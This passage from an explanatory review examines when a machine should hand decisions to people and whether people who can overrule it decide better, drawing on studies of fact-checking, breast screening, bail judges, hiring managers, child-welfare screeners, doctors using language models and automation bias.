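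The participants' main mistake was to trust their own research too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting any neglect of the machine's advice would have added only 0.1. Professionals may differ, because an earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern.

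### What changes when the machine improves

A better machine gives more probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so fewer cases fall in the range where people do better. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that could search the web. They combined Sol's probabilities for 5,000 statements with the V(x) they had measured in 2024, without recruiting new participants.

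| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the machine decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide everything and see its probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy under the best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases handed to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement was slightly better than leaving everything to the machine with GPT-4o, but it would be more than three points worse with Sol. The best policy for Sol still gives people about one statement in seven, but most of these are near the edge of the range where people do better, so handing them over gains little. On average, each 100 statements handed over would add about three correct answers, compared with about five for GPT-4o. The gain is largest, at about 12 per 100, where the machine's probability is 50%. As review becomes more expensive, the range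 of statements worth handing over narrows towards 50%, and Sol should decide everything only if reviewing 100 statements costs more than about 12 errors do.

The estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. This is uncertain, because people may put more trust in a more famous or capable model. Sol is probably also more accurate than measured. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

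### When reviewers have a backlog

The cost of handing over a case also depends on how busy the reviewers are. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a language model that answers questions as they arrive and can pass any of them to a queue for human experts. Each answer comes with a confidence level, such as the number of times the model gives the same answer when it tries the question repeatedly. The best rule is to hand over a question only if

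(1 − the machine's accuracy at that confidence level) × cost of an error > marginal cost of review.

Reviewing one more case takes the expert's time and causes extra waiting, both for that case and for any that arrive later. The burden of adding a case therefore grows with the queue.

Suppose an error costs 100, an expert's time costs 5 per case, and each hour a case spends in the queue or under review costs 2. One expert finishes one case an hour, and for the moment no further cases will arrive. The machine's answer has an 80% chance of being right, so accepting it has an expected error cost of 20.

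| Cases already in the queue | Marginal cost of review | Hand over if the machine's accuracy is below | What to do with the 80% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 | 93% | Hand over |
| 3 | 5 + 2 × 4 = 13 | 87% | Hand over |
| 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | 81% | Hand over |
| 9 | 5 + 2 × 10 = 25 | 75% | Accept the machine's answer |

The case and the machine's answer are the same in every row, but with nine others waiting, review costs more than the error it might prevent. Later arrivals can also reverse the choice. With three cases in the queue, review costs 13. If five more join before the expert catches up, each will wait an extra hour because this case was reviewed. That adds 10, for a total of 23, so the machine's answer should stand.

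Saketos and colleagues simulated 50,000 medical exam questions. A rule that took account of the queue for experts did much better than one that ignored it when questions arrived faster than the experts could answer them, but had no advantage when the experts could keep up. The model assumes that experts are always right, which makes review look more valuable than it is.

A drawback of the rule is that a patient who arrives on a busy night may get the machine's answer, when the same patient would have seen a doctor on a quiet night. A hospital could avoid this by hiring more doctors, and the marginal cost of review indicates roughly how much an additional doctor would be worth.

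### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used a machine's score to decide how many radiologists read each scan. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the trial's AI group, a program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had the final say on every scan.

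About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means an average of 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, which fits the trial's reported 44% fall in reading workload.

The score measures risk, while Chow's rule depends on uncertainty, but here the two nearly coincide. Screening found cancer in 338 of the 53,043 women in the program's group. Even if all 338 had been in the top tenth of scores, only about 6% of those scans would have shown a cancer. The highest-risk scans are therefore the ones where a radiologist's decision is most in doubt, and the machine can classify the others as healthy with near certainty.

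*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods and followed them for two years. Its main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases). The difference could be due to chance, since the results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more with the program. The researchers had decided beforehand that an increase of up to 20% would count as no worse, so the trial shows that reading most scans once, with the program's help, was acceptably safe by this measure.

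Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the program's group and 73.8% in the other. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, so the program did not cause more false alarms. Screening with the program found 76 more cancers (338 compared with 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, according to the counts in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Some would have grown and appeared later, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

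The trial also can't separate the effect of the hand-over rule from the effect of the marks on the scans. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the trial took place in a single screening programme, with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Even so, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that many Swedish regions have started to use the method.

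A software update can change which scans get a second reader. *Performance across different versions* found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, so more than half of those would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule.

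### When the machine's confidence is wrong

All these rules depend on the machine accurately estimating how likely it is to be wrong, and its estimates may be least accurate in unfamiliar cases. If a machine reports 95% confidence on 100 scans from a new type of scanner but is right on only 60 of them, it will pass none of them to a person, and nobody will look at the 40 errors.

Doku sets out a condition for rules that hand over cases below a confidence cut-off. Raising the cut-off never reduces the machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps, provided that the machine is no more accurate on any band of cases than on the cases with higher confidence. Suppose a machine is right on 75 of 100 cases with moderate confidence but only 65 of 100 with high confidence, because many of the high-confidence cases come from a new scanner. Its accuracy on all 200 is 70%. If it hands over the moderate-confidence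 cases, its accuracy on the cases it keeps falls to 65%.

Doku found that whether it helps to pass a machine's least confident cases to a person depends on why the machine is uncertain. It nearly always helped when the machine lacked data, as with a new customer in an online shop, but often didn't when the world had changed. In a test on film ratings, one system based its confidence on how much past data it had, and raising the confidence cut-off backfired as often as it did for a system that abstained at random. A large amount of old data can make a machine confident about tastes that people no longer have. Confidence measures that gave more weight to recent data, or checked whether several models agreed, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

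Similar failures occur in hospitals. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in use that, in an independent test, ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time. A hand-over rule based on such a score would often send doctors to the wrong patients. Before relying on the rule, a hospital can test on its own recent patients whether the machine's more confident answers are more accurate.

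### Tired experts and missing feedback

The person's accuracy can change too, sometimes within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A machine with a specificity of 78% would have raised more false alarms than the radiologists in the early morning but fewer in the late morning.

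Mou and colleagues trained systems to consider the time and the expert's recent results when deciding whether to pass a case to the expert. They tested the systems on sorting pictures, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell as that of three real people had. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary learning to defer, rising from 90.4% to 93.7% for one expert, 91.5% to 93.7% for another, and 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. The systems passed fewer pictures to the expert when the expert was doing badly. Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of each person's working session, since removing all feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern.

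A test on chest X-rays also showed a gain, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to compare, so the benefit in a real hospital is unknown. Records of when each doctor makes mistakes could also be used to monitor staff, and Mou and colleagues recommend using them only to decide which cases to hand over.

Feedback is often missing where the machine has taken over. In Saketos and colleagues' model, nobody learns whether an answer was right unless an expert reviews it. Suppose a machine is right 70% of the time at some confidence level, but experts review its first three answers at that level and all are correct. A simple estimate then puts its accuracy at 100%, so the machine stops passing these cases to experts and the error is never corrected. Underestimates tend to correct themselves, because the machine keeps passing cases to experts, and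 their reviews show that its answers were right more often than estimated.

Saketos and colleagues therefore have the machine use the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the evidence. For a run of 50,000 questions, their formula gives about 1% after three correct answers out of three and 88% after 100 out of 100. The machine hands over many cases at first and fewer as evidence accumulates, though a long queue still makes it hand over fewer. If its accuracy at every confidence level is clearly above or below the cut-off, the total extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

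The same problem affects a machine's information about people. Mou and colleagues point out that a machine that stops handing cases to a tired expert can't detect when the expert has recovered. They suggest handing over an occasional case to check. Breast screening partly solves this problem because a missed cancer often shows up later, though that may take two years.

### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

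Handing over a case replaces the machine's answer with the person's, which wastes information if each has some that the other lacks. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025), a patient has one of four equally likely conditions. The patient's vital signs, which only the machine has, narrow the conditions down to two. What the patient says, which only the doctor hears, narrows them down to a different two, and only one condition fits both. Alone, the machine and the doctor are each right half the time, so half the answers are right whichever cases the machine hands over. If the doctor tells the machine what the patient said, the machine is right every time.

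Private information of this kind is common in medicine. When doctors decide whether to admit a patient with internal bleeding, they may consider whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the standard risk score leaves out. A system could prompt the doctor for that one fact and recalculate.

Under Pugnana and colleagues' rule, the machine asks a person when that person's information is expected to reduce the machine's error by more than a cut-off, which depends on how many questions people have time to answer. This is another use of the value of information. But the example doesn't show that the machine has to make the decision. If the machine passed its own fact to the doctor along with the case, the doctor would also be right every time.

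How much can be gained by combining people's and a machine's opinions, rather than dividing the cases between them, depends on the task. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best possible combination of people's and the machine's probabilities would be right 75.3% of the time. Dividing the cases achieved 74.9%, so combining the probabilities could add very little. But the participants reported only an overall probability, and a specific fact they had found on the web might have been more useful to the machine than that number.

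Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested a system that asks people for part of an assessment. They used about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and divided the reviewing into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. A language model scored every aspect, and the system added human scores for only a few. The simplest version of the method asks a person about an aspect if it matters a lot to the final score and the model's assessment leaves much doubt about it. With 20–30% of the human input, the system predicted the papers' final review scores about as well as with all of it. Those scores came from human reviewers, so the test shows that the system could reproduce their judgement with less human work, but it doesn't show whether that judgement was right.

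## Do people who can overrule a machine decide better than the machine?

In several of the most careful studies, people with the final say made worse decisions on average than the machine would have made alone. A minority did better than the machine, though, and people can be good at catching errors that come from missing or faulty data.

### Formulas, experts and broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl opened the modern debate with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared two ways of making predictions about a person, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. An expert can weigh the facts in their head, or a formula can combine them using weights based on past cases. In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies Meehl reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

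*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) again compared formulas with experts, using 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, which many would have considered their main advantage.

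These studies mostly compare an expert alone with a formula alone. An expert who sees the formula's answer and can override it might do better than either, and Meehl described a case in which they clearly should. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this has private information that is certain and relevant, and should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data. Meehl thought such cases were uncommon, and later advised clinicians with a good formula to depart from it very seldom.

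Arithmetic supports this advice. If a question has only two answers, an override is right exactly when the machine is wrong. Suppose the machine is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person overrides 20 of the 100 at random. On average, 4 overrides correct an error and 16 replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so accuracy falls to 68%. The person breaks even only if the machine was wrong in 10 of the 20 overridden cases, which is two and a half times its usual error rate. If the machine were right 95% of the time, the error rate in the overridden cases would have to be ten times the usual one. Overrides that prevent the more harmful kind of error, such as leaving an infection untreated, can be right less often and still be worthwhile.

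### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges who can overrule an algorithm make better decisions than it does about who should stay in jail before trial. In the large US city studied, judges are supposed to release most defendants and may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A scoring system gives each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, based on facts such as age and criminal record, and recommends release or detention. The judge sees the scores and recommendation in a report that also contains facts the system doesn't use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and any warnings from court staff.

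Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped, because misconduct can be observed only among defendants whom a judge released. If the machine would have released a defendant whom the judge detained, nobody knows whether he would have returned for trial. This is called the selective outcomes problem, and here it is large enough that the data are consistent with almost any answer. The share of judges who did worse than the machine ranges from zero, if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, to 98%, if none would have.

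A second difficulty is that a judge may override the machine without disagreeing about who is risky. Some judges want to release more people than the system's designers did, which is a disagreement about the action threshold. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the machine at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared that judge with a machine that released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

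They estimated that machine's misconduct rate by comparing stricter and more lenient judges. Cases go to whichever judge is on shift, so judges on the same shifts see similar defendants. Suppose some judges release 80% of the defendants below a certain risk score, and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while other judges release 90% and see a rate of 13%. The machine would release everyone below that score, and a straight line through these two points puts its misconduct rate at 14%. Repeating this for a range of scores gives the machine's misconduct rate at each overall release rate. The method depends on extending a line beyond some of the data, but not far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

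On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the machine had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the machine, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. About 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of defendants at random, although this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

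The judges' choices also look surprisingly poor because the defendants they detained appear to have been less risky than those they released. Of those released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since they released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct. That estimate is rough, and the true figure could be as high as 20%, but even then the judges would have been only slightly better than chance at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

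The city's scoring system simply adds up points. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the machine rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues classed judges as "high-skill" if there was at least a 10% chance that they had outperformed the machine. Even with this generous definition, the misconduct rate for the high-skill judges' defendants was on average 1.5 points below the machine's, while the rate for the other judges' defendants was 3.5 points above it. Both groups overrode the machine about equally often, and for defendants who looked much the same on the facts that the machine used, so the high-skill judges did not do better by overriding less often.

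The researchers then built a model to predict each group's release decisions from those facts alone. The two groups' predicted decisions led to almost the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the machine's. But the high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the other judges' actual decisions were worse than predicted. Since the two groups used the shared facts in the same way, most of the difference probably came from how they used private information.

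Court records suggest what some of that information was. The less skilled judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They were more willing than the high-skill judges to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the less skilled ones gave more weight to race, and the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The less skilled judges also became stricter for several shifts after hearing that an unrelated defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

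Better prediction may not fully explain the high-skill judges' advantage. These judges were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If these conditions prevent misconduct, some of the advantage comes from the conditions rather than from choosing the right people to release.

### Hiring managers

Overrides also did badly in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for a simple service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red, using the questions that had best predicted success among earlier workers. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

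The firms' main problem was turnover. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Once a firm introduced the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings evidently contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers whose stays were about 6% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. The test also helped less where exceptions were common, lengthening stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation above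 average.

Here too, nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But managers passed over some applicants one month and hired them in a later one. Among these, green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than the yellow one, a difference that could be due to chance.

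The researchers also had records of output per hour for about a quarter of the workers. They found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, so these records don't suggest that managers were giving up some loyalty to get faster workers.

The evidence is weaker than in the bail study because the firms recorded whom they hired but not whom they made offers to, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. The result was similar, however, when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. More fundamentally, the study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few. It doesn't show that managers are wrong to make occasional exceptions, or that a firm would gain from banning them all. Managers may also have more useful knowledge when they are filling complex jobs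 or will supervise the people they hire.

### Screeners who caught a faulty score

People did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the county's child-welfare hotline, where call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that uses official records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Screeners could override the score, but they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the reports that the program rated most serious.

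The county later discovered that some of the program's inputs had wrongly come through as zero. Screeners had therefore been seeing incorrect scores, though most were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and checked whether screeners had followed the incorrect ones.

Screeners often did not follow the displayed score when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that they were right to do so, since social workers who visited families in this range offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the rest.

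Screeners were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly spotted them only in the program's most serious category. They investigated 57% of the reports wrongly put in that category, compared with 66% of all reports in it.

A screener who ignored the program would also have passed this test, since wrong scores can't mislead someone who doesn't look at them. But the screeners did pay attention to it. Before they had the program, they investigated 58% of the reports that belonged in the most serious category, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

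The result fits Meehl's exception because the screeners had facts that the program lacked. They could look up the county records it had misread, and they had heard the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these screeners had learned the job before the program existed.

The study measures success mainly by the program's own corrected score, so it shows that people can undo some of the damage when a machine malfunctions, but not that they would improve on a working one. The two results are compatible because the bail study tested a working machine. A county could reasonably want people to be able to overrule a broken program even if their overrides do some harm when it is working, depending on how often it breaks and how long failures would otherwise go unnoticed.

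### Doctors and language models

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with a machine did better than people working alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the machine. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the machine, and to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. On tasks that involved making a decision, the combination typically did worse than the better of the two alone.

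The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few of them involved modern language models, but later trials with doctors show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its advantage was lost when a doctor had the final say.

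Results improved in 2025. Goh and colleagues ran another trial, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, in which they asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients, which involves more weighing of risks than diagnosis does. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had a language model and a doctor each make a diagnosis, then had the model set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary reference materials. The model alone scored 90%, but the difference between its score and that of either group that used it was not statistically significant.

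In both trials the doctors clearly did better with the machine's help, but there is no sign that their input improved on the machine's own results. However, written cases are a hard test for doctors because the doctors have no information that the machine lacks. They cannot see, for example, that a patient looks worse than the notes suggest.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of real patients in 15 Nairobi clinics. A language model checked clinicians' notes and warned them about possible mistakes, and the clinicians decided how to respond. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. No patients received care from the model alone, so the study shows that the warnings helped clinicians, but not whether they were right to reject some of them.

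By contrast, the machine did better than doctors in a study of simulated cases that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist doctors worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases and the doctors, who had reference materials, in 36%. In more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and the doctors in 47%.

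Comparing a machine alone with doctors alone does not test overrides. The system gets 17 of every 100 hard cases wrong. A doctor who saw its answers could catch some of those 17 or reject some of the 83 correct ones, and the two scores don't show which would happen more often. The gap between the scores does suggest that a doctor would need a specific reason to disagree.

### When people take little notice of the score

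A person can correct a machine only if they don't simply go along with it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective US university, using 19,545 real applications from the 2022 admissions round. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications to predict an applicant's chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers would see.

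When the models disagreed, their scores were about two points apart on average. Applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often when the higher score was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out an effect of much more than one percentage point. Because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, an effect of that size would still have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

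Lee and colleagues suggest that the officers may have given the score little weight, or may have used it but treated small differences as unimportant. Either approach would protect applicants from an arbitrary choice between models, but the first would also mean that the university gained little from having a score. The experiment can't show whether the officers admitted the right people, because the university has no agreed measure of who should be admitted.

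Officers might have reacted more if the machine had recommended a decision. The university presented its score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cut-off and no recommendation. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examines bail decisions in which judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of certain decisions for the judge, who may, for example, expect more blame if a release against advice goes wrong.

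### What decides whether overrides help

Whether people decide better than the machine depends first on whether they have private information and can use it. Allegheny's screeners had it because the program's data were wrong, and they used it well. Most of the bail judges had it too, but it made their decisions worse. Because private information doesn't guarantee better decisions, an organisation needs to check how accurate people are after they have seen the machine's output, as the fact-checking experiment did with V(x).

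If a fact is common and easy to record, adding it to the machine may work better than relying on people to override the machine. Angelova and colleagues suggest doing this with the private information that the most skilled judges rely on. People would then handle the facts that are too rare or too hard to record, such as the professor's broken leg. They would also handle the machine's faults, as long as they can still look at the original records. A screener who saw only the score, or only the faulty inputs, could not have known that anything was wrong.

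The answer also depends on whether the measured outcome is the one that matters. Bail is an unusually simple case because the law gives judges a single aim. But judges might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with each offence weighted by its cost to society. The share of judges who did worse than the machine was 91%, almost the same as before. Most judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. Only about a third had smaller racial disparities than the machine among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

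In other decisions the aim is less clear, and what looks like a mistake may be deliberate. Lee and colleagues describe Stevenson and Doleac's study of criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges were often lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. This is an error if the only aim is to prevent crime, but it may not be if the judge thinks young people are less to blame for what they do, which a risk score does not measure. Lee and colleagues also cite research by Cheng and colleagues on Allegheny's screeners, which found a 9% gap between the county's investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 20% if it had followed the program alone. Counting only correct predictions would leave out this benefit.

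Finally, an organisation that wants to let only its best people override the machine has to know who they are. A judge's record is some guide, since judges who did one percentage point worse than the machine in the first half of their cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But many judges had too few cases for a reliable individual estimate, even after more than three years. Experience, political party, a law degree and how often they overrode the machine did not predict skill. Past work in law enforcement was the only characteristic that did, and judges who had it were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

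Public pressure can't replace choosing the right people to make decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

Evidence that people catch a machine's errors can also go out of date as the workforce changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who start after the program was introduced, and have never had to judge a family's records without a score, will be as good as earlier screeners at noticing when the score is wrong.

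## Why do people with the final say often fail to use it well?

Some people approve almost everything a machine recommends, and others start to ignore its recommendations after they see it make a mistake. Both groups agree or disagree for reasons that have little to do with whether the machine is right in the case at hand.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight of machines, with an example of each. The report was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.

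| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The machine will work only in the conditions it was built for | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| The machine will hand over unusual cases | A symptom checker in Britain's National Health Service missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | 27 radiologists with varying experience read mammograms less accurately when a machine's suggestion was wrong |
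| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a program's rating of a suspect's risk of reoffending |
| The person has the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines do better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override software that pushed the nose down, and two planes crashed |
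| The person has the means to override | Staff at Polish job centres had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| A person can make up for a poor machine | Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the unsafe cancer treatments that IBM's Watson suggested |
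| The person knows what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often had too little training to interpret a domestic-violence risk score |
| The person is able to do the task | The safety driver of a self-driving Uber was watching television on a phone when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| The person has the right aims | Australian officials had targets for the number of welfare debt notices they issued, and many didn't review them properly |

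These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Experiments say more about the causes.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and prompted them to act. The prompts were usually right, but these participants did worse at monitoring than those who had no computer. They missed events that the computer did not flag, and they followed wrong prompts even when fully reliable instruments showed that the prompts were wrong.

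Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, while those who received only correct advice scored about 85%. Because the second group had good advice, the gap doesn't show how much better the first group would have done without any advice.

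People can also agree with a machine almost all the time without being biased towards it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff using RisCanvi, a program that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time, even though only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. Staff who have no further information about a prisoner may still be right to agree if the program is meant to catch most dangerous prisoners, even if that means many false alarms. A better test of bias than the rate of agreement is whether people disagree more often when the machine's prediction is further from the truth.

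### A monitor who misses the worst errors

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran this test with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. Each participant made 20 predictions of an American high-school student's percentile rank in a maths test, using nine facts such as family background and favourite subject. Before every five predictions, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers selected human estimates that were within 2 percentiles of the model's.

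One group of 108 had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other 184 participants could change them as much as they liked. Accurate predictions earned a bonus in both groups, but nobody learned during the experiment how accurate any prediction was.

People who could not change the estimates chose the model 66% of the time, and being able to change them raised this by 7 percentage points. It also raised people's average confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100. But their changes made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did change a bad estimate, they tended to change it by less. They also stayed closer to the model's estimates than to the almost identical human estimates.

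A likely reason is that the participants knew nothing that the model didn't. If a student with an impressive profile did badly in the test, the same nine facts would mislead both the model and the person checking it, so the model's worst errors could look reasonable. Allegheny's call screeners could look up the original records, and they did notice many wrong scores. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova likewise say that the result probably depends on the monitor's expertise and access to usable information, and on the machine's reliability. Most of their participants still thought that a human should almost always monitor an algorithm's decisions.

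### Rejecting good advice after an error

The Swiss participants knew that the model made errors, but they never saw one. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people who did. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business-school applicants would do as students, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

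An error is a good reason to trust a machine less, but it isn't enough reason to stop using it. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and a person is wrong in 20. If the person sees one of the machine's errors and goes back to deciding alone, they will make twice as many mistakes as the machine would.

In a later study, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could make even small changes to its forecasts. An organisation might therefore allow overrides so that staff will use the machine at all. This can be worthwhile even if the overrides do some harm, as long as ignoring the machine would do more. Limiting the size of the changes would limit the harm.

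### Less effort

Checking takes effort, and the better the machine is, the less often checking finds a mistake. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications and gave some of them a more accurate machine than he gave the others. Recruiters with the better machine spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one.

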